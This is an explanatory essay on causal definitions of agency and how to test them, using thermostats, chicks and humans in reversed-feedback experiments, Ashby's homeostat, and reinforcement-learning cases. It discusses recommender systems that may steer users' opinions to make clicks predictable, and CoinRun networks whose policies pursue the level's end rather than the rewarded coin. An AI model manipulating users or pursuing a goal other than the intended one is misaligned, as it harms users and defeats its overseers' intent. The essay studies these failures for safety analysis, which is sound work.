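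The graph can reveal a mistake in a safety argument even if no one runs the experiments. Some researchers worry that online recommendation systems will nudge users toward extreme views because doing so makes the users' clicks easier to predict. Everitt, one of Kenton's co-authors, had earlier proposed with others that developers reward such a system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of the user's actual clicks. In their diagram, the system had no incentive to change the user's opinions. But developers usually build the user model from records of past clicks. If people reacted differently to recommendations, those records would change, which would change the predicted clicks and therefore the policy that training produced. Kenton and colleagues conclude that a system trained this way could still be influencing opinions in a goal-directed manner, and that the earlier diagram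 did not show this because it left out the mechanisms.

### How can consequences affect a choice?

An arrow from the cheese distribution to the mouse's policy can look like backward causation, because the cheese comes after the choice. Kenton and colleagues explain where such arrows come from with a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses between slot machines with unknown payouts.

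Suppose the left machine pays out on 30% of plays and the right one on 80%. The learner tries both and gradually comes to prefer the right one, which has paid out more often. If someone had swapped the payout rates before it began, it would have come to prefer the left. The payout rates affect the first reward, which then affects the learner's policy for the second play, and that policy affects which machine it chooses next.

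To get from this sequence to a mechanised graph, Kenton and colleagues take three steps:

1. They draw two successive plays. Each play has a choice and a reward, along with their mechanisms, which are the learner's policy and the payout rates. The second policy depends on what happened in the first play.
2. They remove the first choice and the first reward from the picture. The path that ran from the payout rates through the first reward to the second policy becomes a direct arrow.
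3. They merge the two policies into one variable and the two sets of payout rates into another. Observing a merged variable means observing its second version, while intervening on it means setting both.

The resulting graph contains one choice, one reward and an arrow from the payout rates to the policy. The arrow is terminal because nothing in the model comes after the reward. The graph combines many plays into one, so the results of earlier choices appear to affect the present choice, although no effect travels back in time.

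Ånestrand works out this folding in general for systems that learn over time. The folded graph describes the state in which learning has settled, so it can't describe a learner that never settles. The meaning of the arrow also depends on how the learner updates its policy. A bandit learner that stopped exploring after one lucky play on the worse machine might keep playing that machine. The payout rates would then have affected its policy, but the policy would not be the best one.

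An experimenter who changes the payout rates has to keep the new rates in place until the learner has had time to respond, as with the ice in the mouse example. Measuring the resulting policy exactly would take infinitely many plays.

### Where does feedback control fit?

The graph of ordinary variables can't contain a loop, so we have to represent a thermostat using separate variables for each moment. The temperature at noon affects the heater's output at noon, which affects the temperature a minute later. If someone opens a window just before noon, the temperature drops and the output rises. The existing arrow from temperature to output accounts for this. The thermostat's policy, which is to multiply the error by 19, stays the same, so there is no new arrow into the policy.

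A system's resistance to disturbances, however strong, therefore adds no mechanism edge. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) calls an intervention on an ordinary variable "post-policy" because it happens after the policies are set, and an intervention on a mechanism "pre-policy" because agents can still take it into account.

The framework also does not count the extra output of a weakened heater as a new policy, because Algorithm 1 holds the sensed temperature fixed while it varies the heater's strength. At 19 degrees, the thermostat calls for 19 units of output whether the heater is strong or weak, so Algorithm 1 draws no arrow.

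A system that can observe a change may respond to it without changing its policy. Suppose the mouse can see the cheese before it chooses. As long as *p* is above one half, its best policy is to go toward the cheese, wherever that is. If we then put the cheese mostly on the left, the mouse will mostly go left under the same policy. A frozen network could follow the same rule and find the cheese just as often, but that would not make it an agent on the causal definition. The mouse and the network would behave differently only if the ice usually carried them to the side they hadn't chosen. The mouse could then learn to go away from the cheese in order to reach it, while the network would keep heading toward the cheese and sliding the wrong way.

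### The verdicts on thermostats and frozen policies

Algorithm 2 finds no decision and no agent in an existing thermostat because no mechanism edge leads into the policy.

If we start the experiment before anyone has built the thermostat, the policy does depend on the heater's mechanism, because designers who know that the heater cools the room will probably wire the thermostat differently. The procedure now finds an agent, but the system being tested is the thermostat together with the process that created it.

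By the same reasoning, a frozen policy is generally not an agent, but the policy together with its training process is. In the retraining test, which is a small part of Algorithm 1, we vary one mechanism (what the controls do) and observe another (the policy that training produces). A positive result therefore applies to the policy together with its training process.

Humans count as agents without reference to how they evolved, because they usually change their policies when they learn, often just by being told, that their actions have new consequences. Kenton and colleagues write only that a learned policy is not an agent "in general", so a frozen network could still be one if its behaviour changes with what it reads during an episode. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025), which adopts their definition under the name of functional agency, makes a similar distinction. It classes the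 thermostat's behaviour as fixed but credits language models with a contextual kind of adaptation.

Whether a thermostat counts as an agent depends on how much of its history we include, which may seem odd. Kenton and colleagues admit that considering the creation process may be inconvenient. Whether it is worthwhile depends on the question. An engineer explaining why a thermostat keeps a room warm would have to mention the people who designed it, but could ignore them when predicting what it will do if the heater breaks.

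### Who decides what counts as a mechanism?

Kenton and colleagues announced their paper on the AI Alignment Forum. In a reply, Ryan Carey, who had worked with several of them on causal models of incentives, accepted that the definition works once someone has divided the variables into ordinary ones and mechanisms. But a physical system doesn't come divided this way. Carey asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. He also asked whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a representation of a desire to save its queen and, if so, how accurate the ant's beliefs about the battle must be. He doubted that such questions had objectively right answers, and thought the definition did more to show how hard it is to identify agents than to provide a way to identify them.

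Everitt agreed that the method relies on the division between mechanisms and ordinary variables, but replied that the bandit derivation supplies a natural one. If we start with only the ordinary variables of a repeated game, the mechanisms are whatever stays constant within a play but can change between plays. The reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so, like the thermostat, it inherits its agency from the process that made it.

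This is a good answer for trained networks, since training usually consists of many separate episodes. It also partly answers Carey's worry about representations, because the bandit learner doesn't need to represent its influence on the world. The rewards from its earlier choices are enough to change its policy. The answer is weaker for a system that runs only once, or whose operation doesn't divide into similar episodes, because someone still has to decide what counts as a repetition.

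Ånestrand, whose thesis Everitt helped to supervise, found that the difficulty remains even for repeated games. When two learners share an environment, we can treat both policies as mechanisms, or treat one learner's changing policy as an ordinary part of the other's environment. Learning may converge for one and not the other. Ånestrand concludes that the same starting state can yield different numbers of agents, and that we would have to consider every way of dividing up the variables to find them all.

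### Can anyone run the experiment?

Another reader asked how much computing the method would need. Kenton, who had not studied the question in detail, thought it would grow with the square of the number of variables. The number of pairs does grow that way, but Algorithm 1 as written may have to test each pair under every combination of settings of the remaining variables. With 20 two-valued variables, there are 380 ordered pairs and up to 262,144 combinations for each. The paper mentions that more efficient methods exist if one makes further assumptions. Kenton also suggested merging variables when the method needs too much computing.

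Some of the experiments are impossible. For example, we can't rerun human evolution in a world where pulling a hand away from a flame makes the burn worse. Everitt replied that the main value of the work was to clarify concepts, and that whether practical algorithms existed was "almost irrelevant". This seems right for the thermostat, because we can imagine what its designers would have done, and the definition helps us see what follows from that.

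A thought experiment is less satisfactory for trained networks, because nobody can work out by imagination what a training process would have produced. But people can rerun training. Two runs would be enough for the paddle network, one for each arrangement of the controls, while a large language model could need another full training run for every additional setting of a mechanism. *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), the summary of the later journal version, stated the claim more carefully than the original abstract. It offered a way to discover the presence of agents "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions".

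### How much depends on the choice of variables?

How the definition classifies a variable can depend heavily on which other variables the modeller includes. Kenton and colleagues give an example with three variables: a blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer built from it, and whether its readings are correct. With all three in the model, the blueprint is a decision and correct readings are the utility. If the modeller leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. If the modeller instead leaves out the correctness of the readings, the blueprint is still the decision, but the thermometer becomes the utility.

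Likewise, if we left the cheese out of the mouse model, the mouse would still adapt to the ice so as to end up on the right, and Algorithm 2 would label its position as the utility. If we added the mouse's hunger as an effect of eating, and the mouse cared about cheese only because it was hungry, the cheese would turn out to be a means of relieving hunger. So a terminal edge marks the last thing in the model that the system adapts for, but the system may care about something further that the model leaves out.

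The number of agents can also depend on how detailed the model is. In actor-critic training, one component chooses actions and another predicts how much reward they will bring. A detailed model contains two agents, an actor that seeks high predictions and a critic that seeks accurate ones. A coarser model contains a single agent that seeks reward. Kenton expected that merging variables in this way would rarely affect whether the procedure finds any agent at all, but said he had no results to prove it. Leaving variables out can affect whether it finds one. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a man who waters his lawn with a sprinkler. In a model that contained only the sprinkler and the grass, he would have no agency if the sprinkler broke, even though he could still walk around his garden.

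*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that any measurement of agency depends on arbitrary choices, including where the system ends, which causal variables to use and which changes in behaviour count as adaptation. For example, a policy that maps each observation to an action is adaptive if any change of output counts, but not if we treat the whole policy as one fixed function that always gives the same output for the same input. Powers and Kenton disagree about the thermostat in nearly the same way, and on Abel's account neither is mistaken.

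"Arbitrary" seems too strong, however. Kenton and colleagues require a modeller to specify how to measure and set every variable, including the mechanisms. After that, the modeller can't choose the result of an experiment. Anyone who swaps the paddle game's controls after training and holds the screen fixed will find the same policy as before, and anyone can test whether swapping them before training produces a different one. The modeller's purpose also gives reasons to prefer some variables to others. A safety evaluator who leaves out the variable that a system is most likely to harm has chosen badly, even if the resulting graph is correct.

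## What happens when the effect of an action is reversed?

Reversing the effect of an action is the clearest way to identify a system that resists disturbances well but can't adapt when the effects of its actions change. After the reversal, each correction such a system makes adds to the error it should have removed.

Suppose a controller removes half of the error at every step. When a draught leaves the room 4 degrees too cold, the error falls to 2 degrees, then to 1 and 0.5. If we now rewire the heater so that it cools, the controller still answers an error of 4 degrees with a change of 2 degrees, but the change goes the wrong way. The error rises to 6, then to 9 and 13.5. This is positive feedback, in which an error leads to actions that enlarge it. For a controller that corrects a fraction *k* of the error at each step:

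normal heater: next error = (1 − *k*) × error

reversed heater: next error = (1 + *k*) × error

Whenever *k* is between 0 and 1, the error shrinks with a normal heater and grows with a reversed one. With *k* at 0.9, a normal heater cuts an error of 4 to 0.4 in one step, while a reversed one raises it to 7.6 and then to 14.4. So a controller that counters disturbances more strongly when the heater is normal also makes the error grow faster when it is reversed. Halving the heater's strength does far less harm. The original controller would still reduce the error, from 4 to 3 and then to 2.25, but more slowly.

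An error of exactly zero stays at zero under both equations, so the runaway begins only when something else disturbs the room.

To recover, the controller needs some way to change its own response. We could add a second loop that counts how many times in a row the error has grown, and flips the direction of the response after three increases:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
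| Normal heater | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Reversed heater | 4 | 6 | 9 | 13.5 | 20.3 | 30.4 |
| Reversed heater, with second loop | 4 | 6 | 9 | 13.5 | 6.75 | 3.4 |

The second loop has no information about why the error grew. If it flipped after a single increase, a gust through the window would make a working controller push the wrong way for a step before flipping back. Waiting for three increases prevents most of these mistakes, but the error more than triples before the loop flips.

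A runaway can also help to confirm what a system was controlling. If a network moves a paddle to control its distance from the ball, swapping the left and right controls should make it drive the paddle away from the ball until the paddle hits the edge of the screen. A network that had memorised a sequence of moves would instead trace the mirror image of its usual path.

### Chicks in a looking-glass runway

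If animals are control systems, as Powers held, reversing the effect of their movements should disable them. In *An approach through the looking-glass*, Hershberger (1986) tested this on 40 hungry chicks that had hardly walked anywhere before. Each chick stood in a straight runway with a food cup it had learned to eat from. Photocells tracked the chick's shadow, and a motor moved the cup in the same direction as the chick.

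For 20 chicks, the cup moved half as far as the chick, so a chick that walked 10 centimetres toward it got 5 centimetres closer. For the other 20, the cup moved twice as far as the chick, so walking 10 centimetres toward it left it 10 centimetres further away. These chicks could reach the food only by walking away from it. If *F* is 1 in an ordinary runway, it was 0.5 for the first group and −1 for the second, the same values as for the weakened and the reversed heater. For half of each group, only the cup moved. The other half stood inside a long box that moved with the cup, so everything they could see shifted together.

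The chicks with weakened feedback reached the cup on 99% of trials when only the cup moved and on 94% when the whole scene moved. The chicks with reversed feedback reached it on 35% and 22%. When Hershberger then switched the motor off, these same chicks reached the stationary cup on 100% and 97% of trials, so they could walk to the food and wanted it.

The chicks had ten trials a day for ten days, and some did learn. When only the cup moved, a piece of glitter tape on the wall marked the place where chick and cup would meet. The runway stood still, so a chick could walk normally to the tape and meet the cup there. Every chick in this group improved at first, and nine of the ten at some point succeeded four times in a row from the furthest starting place, about half a metre away. Then they all got worse. They began to turn toward the cup before reaching the tape, and so chased it away. By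 the ninth day, they were doing worse than the chicks whose whole surroundings moved.

Five of the ten chicks in the moving box never got past the nearest starting place, less than 8 centimetres from the cup. But chick No. 3 succeeded on 54 of its last 60 trials. It faced the side wall with its neck stretched, looked above the cup, and sidestepped until the glitter tape was straight ahead. Then it lowered its head and ate. If it stopped in the wrong place and lowered its head, it chased the cup away just as the others did. Another chick became afraid of the cup after being struck by it several times, but couldn't escape because running away brought the cup closer.

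Hershberger concluded that the chicks had at best "reorganized their task, rather than themselves". This fits chick No. 3 well, because it found a new route to the food but did not change how it approached things it looked at. The experiment is weaker evidence that chicks can't relearn how to approach, because each had at most 100 minutes of practice. Hershberger accepted that, on Powers's theory, they might have relearned eventually.

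*Motivational Mechanisms and Outcome Expectancies Underlying the Approach Bias toward Addictive Substances* offers another explanation for the failures, treating the runway as a conflict between two kinds of learning. An animal tends to approach whatever it associates with food, and it separately learns which actions bring food. On this reading, a chick might have learned that walking away brought the food but been unable to stop itself from running at the cup. An experimenter who watched only its behaviour would see a policy that failed to adapt and would miss what the chick had learned.

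### Half a second in the wrong direction

People recover from a reversal much faster, but not immediately. *The Hierarchical Behavior of Perception* (Marken, 1991) describes an experiment published earlier in *Levels of Intention in Behavior* (Marken and Powers, 1989). Participants used a mouse to keep a cursor on a moving target. At intervals, the computer reversed the mouse's effect without moving the cursor, so the reversal changed the mechanism without adding a disturbance. A simulated control loop did the same task.

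For about half a second after each reversal, the person and the simulation both responded to a small error by making it larger, and the error grew exponentially. Then the person abruptly changed direction and brought the cursor back, while the simulation's error went off the graph. Anyone can try this in Marken's online version, *Levels of Control*. According to its instructions, the brief runaway is virtually impossible to avoid.

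Marken and Powers took this as evidence of two loops, a fast one that moves the cursor and a slower one that changes how the fast one responds to error. They needed such evidence because it is hard to show that a single-level model could not produce the same behaviour, as they concede at the start of the paper (reprinted in Marken's *Mind Readings*).

It is less clear what the slower loop controls. Marken wrote in 1991 that it controls the relationship between mouse and cursor movements, but *Levels of Control* describes it as controlling the quality of the tracking. A disturbance test could help distinguish the two. The computer could jerk the cursor so violently that tracking became poor, without changing the mouse's effect on the cursor. If the slower loop controls quality, people might change how they respond to error, which they would have no reason to do if it controls the relationship.

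The second loop could also be slower because its perception takes longer to form. Marken, Mansell and Khatib (2013), in *Motor Control as the Control of Perception*, asked students to keep one feature of an animated display constant by pressing a button whenever it changed. The feature was the shape of an object, its direction of motion, or the order in which large, medium and small objects appeared. The students could control shape even at the fastest speed, but their control of the order improved significantly only when the animation slowed to 450 milliseconds a frame. Since they pressed the same button each time, the delay must have come from perceiving the feature. Applying this explanation to the recovery from a reversal is a further guess.

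The half-second recovery may not involve much learning. *Levels of Control* notes that even someone practised at ordinary tracking will probably take a while to learn to regain control after a reversal. People who have experienced several reversals may have two policies ready and switch between them.

Other changes take longer to deal with. *Predicting Human Control Adaptation from Statistical Variations in Tracking Error* (van Ham, Pool and Mulder, 2022) cites research from the 1960s in which people generally adapted within two to five seconds to a change in the system they were steering. They had to detect the change, work out what it was, and then adjust their responses.

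van Ham and colleagues studied detection by asking six trained people to press a button when they noticed such a change during a tracking task. The best prediction came from assuming that people notice when the error, or its rate of change, exceeds 3.9 times its usual standard deviation. Even this rule signalled a change too early in about 9% of cases and missed it in about 12%. As with the loop that waits for three increases, a detector based on error has to trade false alarms against delay.

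### Learning a reversed mapping

In *Learning course adjustments during arm movements with reversed sensitivity derivatives*, Abdelghani and Tweed (2010) gave five people far more practice than the chicks had. The participants used a joystick to move a cursor to a target, which jumped sideways partway through each movement. After 1,000 ordinary trials, the researchers reversed the joystick in both directions for another 3,000 or 4,000 trials over several days.

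At first, the participants tended to start in the wrong direction, and to correct in the wrong direction when the target jumped. By the end, their movements were about as accurate as with the normal joystick, and many showed no initial error in the wrong direction. All five had learned a new policy for correcting errors. Two never managed to say what had changed about the joystick, and none felt that working this out helped. They did best when they chased the target without thinking about their hands.

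Abdelghani and Tweed explain why reversals are harder to learn than other changes by using the "sensitivity derivatives" of their title, which measure how much an error changes when a person changes a command to the muscles. Suppose someone throws a ball a metre short. If throwing harder sends it further, trying a little harder next time will reduce the miss. Goggles that magnify the scene may make this adjustment too large or too small, but it will still be in the right direction. If throwing harder made the ball land shorter, the same way of learning would enlarge the miss with every throw. Learning from one throw to the next is a slower feedback loop than control within a throw, and its errors also grow if the learner assumes the wrong sign for the effect of a command. To recover, the learner has to revise that sign.

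People can learn part of a reversal and not the rest. In an earlier experiment that Abdelghani and Tweed discuss, Gritsenko and Kalaska trained people to reach for mirror-reversed targets that stayed still. When a target later jumped in the middle of a reach, many people who had learned to aim correctly still made their first correction in the wrong direction. Like chick No. 3, they had found a new way to get to the target but kept an old response to error. The participants had never practised with jumping targets, and Abdelghani and Tweed's later experiment showed that practice can change the corrections as well.

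Researchers disagree about how much of this learning is deliberate. *Indirect feedback hinders explicit sensorimotor adaptation* says people overcome mirror reversal mainly by conscious strategy. In its mirror experiment, 42 of the 50 participants with direct feedback on their movements counted as learners, compared with 33 of the 71 who received feedback as a number. *Implicit Visuomotor Adaptation Remains Limited after Several Days of Training* suggests that the automatic process might work poorly under a mirror reversal because the error keeps changing sign and the learner may have to acquire a new structure for the task instead of adjusting a familiar one. The participants who chased the target without thinking had thousands of trials, so strategy may matter most early on.

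Knowing about a reversal doesn't always prevent a first reaction in the wrong direction. In a study by Day and Lyon that Abdelghani and Tweed also describe, people were told to move in the opposite direction whenever a target jumped. After several hundred trials, their first reaction still followed the target, and the intended movement came afterwards.

### Is adaptation only a slower feedback loop?

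The half-second recovery suggests that adaptation might be feedback control at a higher level. Ashby's homeostat, a machine with four electrically connected units, shows how far this idea can be taken. Each unit had a pivoted magnet that currents from the units could turn. With suitable settings, the magnets returned to the centre whenever someone pushed them. If a magnet swung more than about 45 degrees from the centre, a switch moved to the next of 25 settings, whose values Ashby had taken from a table of random numbers. Four such switches gave 390,625 combinations.

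In one test, the operator connected a single unit to itself and reversed the polarity of the connection. The magnet's deflection grew until it tripped the switch, and the first new setting happened to restore stability. After a second reversal, the switch went through three settings that failed before a fourth worked. Ashby called systems with this kind of outer loop ultrastable. An ordinary automatic pilot with its ailerons connected backwards would make a roll worse until the plane crashed. A homeostat connected the same way would also make the roll worse at first, but would then try other settings. It could recover without detecting the crossed connections if it found a good setting in time.

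In *From Reorganization to Evolution and Back*, Powers (2009) credits Ashby as the model for his own theory of learning, which he called reorganisation. When an important quantity in the body strays from its reference value, the parameters of the control loops change at random until the error is gone. Powers contrasted reorganisation, in which bad results make a behaviour change, with reinforcement, in which good results make it persist.

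Powers thought random changes were hopelessly slow until he read about the bacterium *E. coli*, which swims in a straight line while the concentration of food rises and tumbles in a random new direction when it falls. A learning system can likewise keep changing its parameters in one direction while the error shrinks, and choose a new direction at random when the error grows. Powers reports that in one two-parameter model, this method was 50 to 70 times as efficient as jumping at random.

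Engineers build adaptive controllers on a similar plan, with one loop that corrects errors and another that adjusts the first one's parameters. The controller with the second loop is a very small example, and we can write it as two equations:

next error = (1 − 0.5 × *s* × *b*) × error

next *s* = −*s* if the error has just grown three times in a row, and otherwise *s*

Here *b* is 1 for a normal heater and −1 for a reversed one, and *s* is the controller's adjustable sign, which starts at 1. After the reversal, *s* × *b* is −1 and the error grows by half at each step. Once *s* flips, the product is 1 again and the error halves at each step. These equations never change, so an engineer can treat the whole controller as one fixed system whose variables are the error, the sign and the count of increases. Ashby made the same observation about the homeostat, which seems to change its behaviour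 if we watch only the magnets but follows a single permanent law if we include the positions of its switches.

This matters for the causal definition. If we count *s* as part of the policy, reversing the heater changes the policy, and the controller adapts. If we count *s* as something the controller remembers, its policy is the pair of equations, and the reversal leaves them as they were. Everitt's suggestion of treating as mechanisms whatever stays constant within a play would make the answer depend on when the sign can flip. A sign that can flip only between plays belongs to the policy, while one that flips during a play is an ordinary variable. (A network with frozen weights can also keep a memory during an episode, so the same choice arises there.)

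Calling adaptation a slower loop doesn't specify which changes it can handle, and a system may adapt to one change in mechanism but not to another. In a second experiment, Abdelghani and Tweed combined a mirror reflection of the joystick's effect with a turn of 30 degrees. The result is a reflection about a tilted line, so movements along that line keep their direction while movements across it reverse. A controller that could only flip a single sign would always be wrong about one of the two. All five human participants learned the mapping, though more slowly than the plain reversal, and none could describe it afterwards.

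Adaptation can come from foresight as well as from slower feedback. A thermostat's designers can account for a reversed heater before anyone feels cold, and the causal definition doesn't require a new policy to come about in any particular way.

### Which variable does the outer loop protect?

In the worked example, both loops serve the same purpose, since the second uses the room's temperature error to restore control of that temperature. *A neural implementation model of feedback-based motor learning* describes a similar arrangement in people and other animals. When an experimenter rotates the visual feedback of a reach, the error a person sees first leads them to correct the movement as they make it. Over repeated reaches, it leads them to aim differently from the start, until no correction is needed.

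Powers considered both this arrangement and one in which the loops control different things. In the older version of reorganisation, the outer loop monitors quantities such as the concentration of glucose in the blood, and changes whatever behaviour is failing to keep them steady. A hungry animal may control its distance from food by sight, but the outer loop depends on what eating does to its body. In the newer version, a control loop reorganises when its own error persists. Powers describes a simulated arm in which 14 loops each had to control one joint, though at first every loop pulled on all 14 joints. Each loop adjusted its outputs according to its own error, and by the end most of the unwanted connections had disappeared.

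Keeping the outer loop's variable steady may restore the inner loop's variable only by luck or good design. Di Paolo describes simulated evolution that produced robots able to steer toward a light while keeping the activity of their artificial neurons within bounds. When the experimenter swapped a robot's left and right sensors, its neural activity went out of bounds. This allowed the connections between neurons to change, and the robot eventually sought the light again. The outer loop did not measure the distance to the light. Evolution had favoured robots that were stable while seeking light, which may be why bringing neural activity back within bounds also restored light-seeking.

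The outer loop could control a different variable from the inner loop. Suppose a landlord who never visits the room adjusts the thermostat only when the heating bill is too high. After someone reverses the heater's effect, it runs at full power, chills the room, and raises the bill. The landlord tries one setting after another until the heater turns off. The bill is then acceptable, but the room stays at 10 degrees, its temperature without heating. Someone who tested the outer loop, which consists of the landlord's adjustments, would find that it controls the bill.

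Training a neural network can be like this. Within an episode, the paddle network's policy may keep the paddle under the ball. Across episodes, the training algorithm acts as an outer loop that changes the weights to raise the network's reward. If we swap the game's controls and retrain the network, the score recovers, and the gap between paddle and ball becomes small again only because a small gap earns points. If we also changed the scoring so that the network earned a point whenever the ball reached the floor, training would raise the score by producing a policy that keeps the paddle out of the way.

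Training isn't exactly like a control loop. A thermostat has a reference value, and the homeostat stopped changing its settings once its magnets were stable, but training usually pushes reward upward with no target level. Most training algorithms also calculate a promising direction in which to change the weights, whereas the homeostat just tried its next setting. So training is more like a search for the best available policy than a way to keep reward at a set value.

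An animal also keeps its outer loop, the process that changes how it responds to disturbances, while a network usually loses its outer loop when training ends. The homeostat would be in the same position as the network if someone disconnected its switches after it had found a stable setting. It would still correct small pushes, but after the next reversal it would amplify them, like the automatic pilot with crossed ailerons.

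## Does retraining reveal the network's goal or the goal of its training?

Training rewards a network for its results, and quite different policies can get the same results. The network may have learned a policy that worked only because of how its training levels happened to look. If so, retraining it in a changed world can suggest a different goal than watching the frozen network does.

The standard example is CoinRun, a platform game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test how well networks handle levels they weren't trained on. A character starts at the far left and has to get past fixed and moving obstacles to a single coin at the far right. Only the coin earns a reward. The level ends when the character gets the coin, dies by hitting an obstacle, or reaches the limit of 1,000 steps.

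Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained networks on 100,000 such levels for 200 million time steps, always with the coin against the wall at the right end. They then put the coin in random places and ran the networks without further training. The networks still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, where a network keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them to pursue something other than what earned the reward. If the networks had died or got stuck on the new levels, that would have shown a lack of skill.

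### Where was the network going?

A character that runs from one end of a level to the other will hit many coins by accident. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, found that a network trained in the standard way still got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. It suggests that the difference may come only from the trained network's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues similarly worked out how often a policy that treated the coin as invisible would miss it. Their networks missed it less often, so the coin may have influenced their policies somewhat.

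Moving the coin disturbs the character's distance from it. The networks did little to close the gap, which is good evidence that they were not controlling this distance. They might instead have been heading for the tall wall that always stood beside the coin, or just going right. To find out, Langosco and colleagues let the character pass through the wall. It reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time.

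"Going right" is an odd controlled variable, because it has no reference value at which the network would stop. The network might control the character's speed to the right, or it might hold down the right button except when an obstacle is in the way. Pushing the character back to the left wouldn't show that the network controls its position, even if the character then covered the lost ground. A character that always runs at full speed would also cover that ground, but it would stay behind where it would have been without the push. The networks clearly adjusted their jumps to obstacles they had never met, which a fixed list of moves could not do.

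Langosco and colleagues used actor-critic training, in which the actor chooses actions and the critic predicts reward. The reward depended on the coin, but the actor and critic learned different things. Across 950 images, the critic's predictions were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, whether or not a coin was visible, so they depended mostly on the end of the level. When the wall let the character through, the predictions peaked just before the character reached it, but the actor kept going right.

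### Retraining with the coin elsewhere

Langosco and colleagues also trained new networks with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Even when only 2% of levels had a randomly placed coin, the new networks missed the coin far less often. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that scattering the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough to train a network that could handle coins anywhere.

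The retraining test therefore indicates that the coin is the goal, because training produces a different policy when the coin is in different places. Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, this is a result about the policy together with its training process. The first network went right when the coin moved, and the retraining result does not show that it had been pursuing the coin all along and failed to find it.

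In CoinRun, we didn't need to retrain anything to learn that training favours coins, because the game's rules reward collecting them. Retraining is more informative when nobody can easily tell what the reward depends on, as with the recommendation system whose predicted clicks came from a model of its users.

Even then, the answer depends on how the experimenter changes the training. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why. Suppose a mouse in a maze earns at most 1 point per level for reaching cheese, and the cheese is in the top-left corner except in a fraction *α* of levels. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most *α* points per level on average. Training rarely finds the very best policy, so suppose it may stop anywhere within *ε* points of the best. Then:

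if *α* ≤ *ε*, training may stop at a policy that goes to the corner and ignores the cheese

For example, if the cheese is outside the corner in 1% of levels, a policy of always going to the corner loses at most 0.01 points. If training can stop 0.02 points short of the best score, it could end with this policy.

The researchers then varied *α* from one level in 100,000 to one in 10. In the corner game, ordinary training kept producing networks that headed for the corner until the cheese was elsewhere in about 10% of levels. In a second game, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, about 1% was enough. Someone who retrained the corner network with the cheese moved in 1% of levels might conclude that the training process did not adapt to the cheese's location, but would conclude that it did if the cheese were moved in 10%.

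Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried training in which a second algorithm selects levels where the network's regret, its shortfall from the best possible score, is high. A network that ignores the cheese has high regret wherever the cheese is away from the corner, so the algorithm selects more such levels. In the corner game, every version of this method produced cheese-seekers at 1%. The most advanced version, which could edit levels and was given the best possible score for each, did well in all three of the researchers' games at every proportion above zero. But in a more complex game with keys and chests, a version that estimated the best score from experience did worse than ordinary training.

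Two training processes can use the same reward rule and starting levels and still produce networks that pursue different things. The goal of the training can differ from the reward rule because it also depends on which levels the network encounters and how thoroughly the algorithm searches.

### A high score from a list of moves

The CoinRun network reacted to the screen. In the original version of the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of Atari games for testing learning algorithms, a program could score well without using the screen at all. Every game started in the same state and contained no randomness, so the same sequence of moves always had the same result.

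*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) describes an algorithm called the Brute that took advantage of this. It records everything it has tried, follows the best sequence of moves so far, and occasionally makes a random move to look for a better one. After 50 million frames of the game Asterix, it averaged 6,909 points, nearly twice the 3,501 of DQN, the learning system that also played Breakout. It also outscored DQN at Space Invaders, by 1,432 to 673, but scored lower in the other three games tested, including Freeway, where it got 1.1 to DQN's 32.2. In an earlier comparison with different rules, it had beaten the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games.

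Machado and colleagues introduced sticky actions to discourage this kind of memorising. At each time step, the game has a 25% chance of repeating the player's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. Each repetition works like a small shove, because it puts the player somewhere its own move would not have led. The lasting 25% chance is also a change in mechanism, because it makes the effects of the player's choices less reliable.

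| Game | The Brute, no sticky actions | The Brute, sticky actions | DQN, no sticky actions | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

DQN's policy depends on what is on the screen, so it can respond to a repeated move. *Dopamine* (2018), which describes a software framework for such experiments, found a somewhat larger effect. Sticky actions usually lowered the scores of DQN and a later system, Rainbow, but both still learned, and Rainbow continued to outscore DQN. *First return, then explore* (2020) argues that matching human scores should still be possible with sticky actions, since the games were made for people.

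Machado and colleagues trained the Brute from scratch with sticky actions, so their results show how poorly its learning method performed with them. They did not disturb a finished sequence, but we can work out what would happen. The sequence is a list of button presses that does not depend on what is on the screen. If we moved the player 30 pixels to the left, the next press would be the same, and nothing in the list would bring the player back.

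The experimenter has to disturb the game during play. An older precaution was to start each game with a random number of idle moves, but Machado and colleagues report that methods like the Brute still do well under it. After the idle moves, the game is as predictable as before, so an algorithm can memorise a good sequence of moves for each starting point.

Under the retraining test, however, the memorised sequence appears goal-directed. If we had swapped left and right before the Brute began, it would have found the same sequence with those two actions exchanged just as easily. The policy would have been different if the actions had had different effects, so the sequence and the search that produced it together meet the causal definition. Applying this result to the sequence alone would mean attributing a desire for a high score to a list of button presses.

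### Five systems under both tests

| System | Disturbing it while it runs | Changing the world before its creation | Agent on the causal definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock that happens to fit a pipe | It corrects nothing | The rock is the same | No |
| Thermostat | It keeps the temperature at its sensor near the reference value | Its designers would probably wire it differently | Only together with its designers |
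| Memorised sequence | It corrects nothing | The search would find another sequence | Only together with the search |
| CoinRun network trained with the coin at the end | It gets past new obstacles but runs past a moved coin | Training would produce a network that goes to the coin | Generally only together with its training |
| Human | They correct many kinds of error | No need to go back so far, since people change their policies when they learn of a change | Yes |

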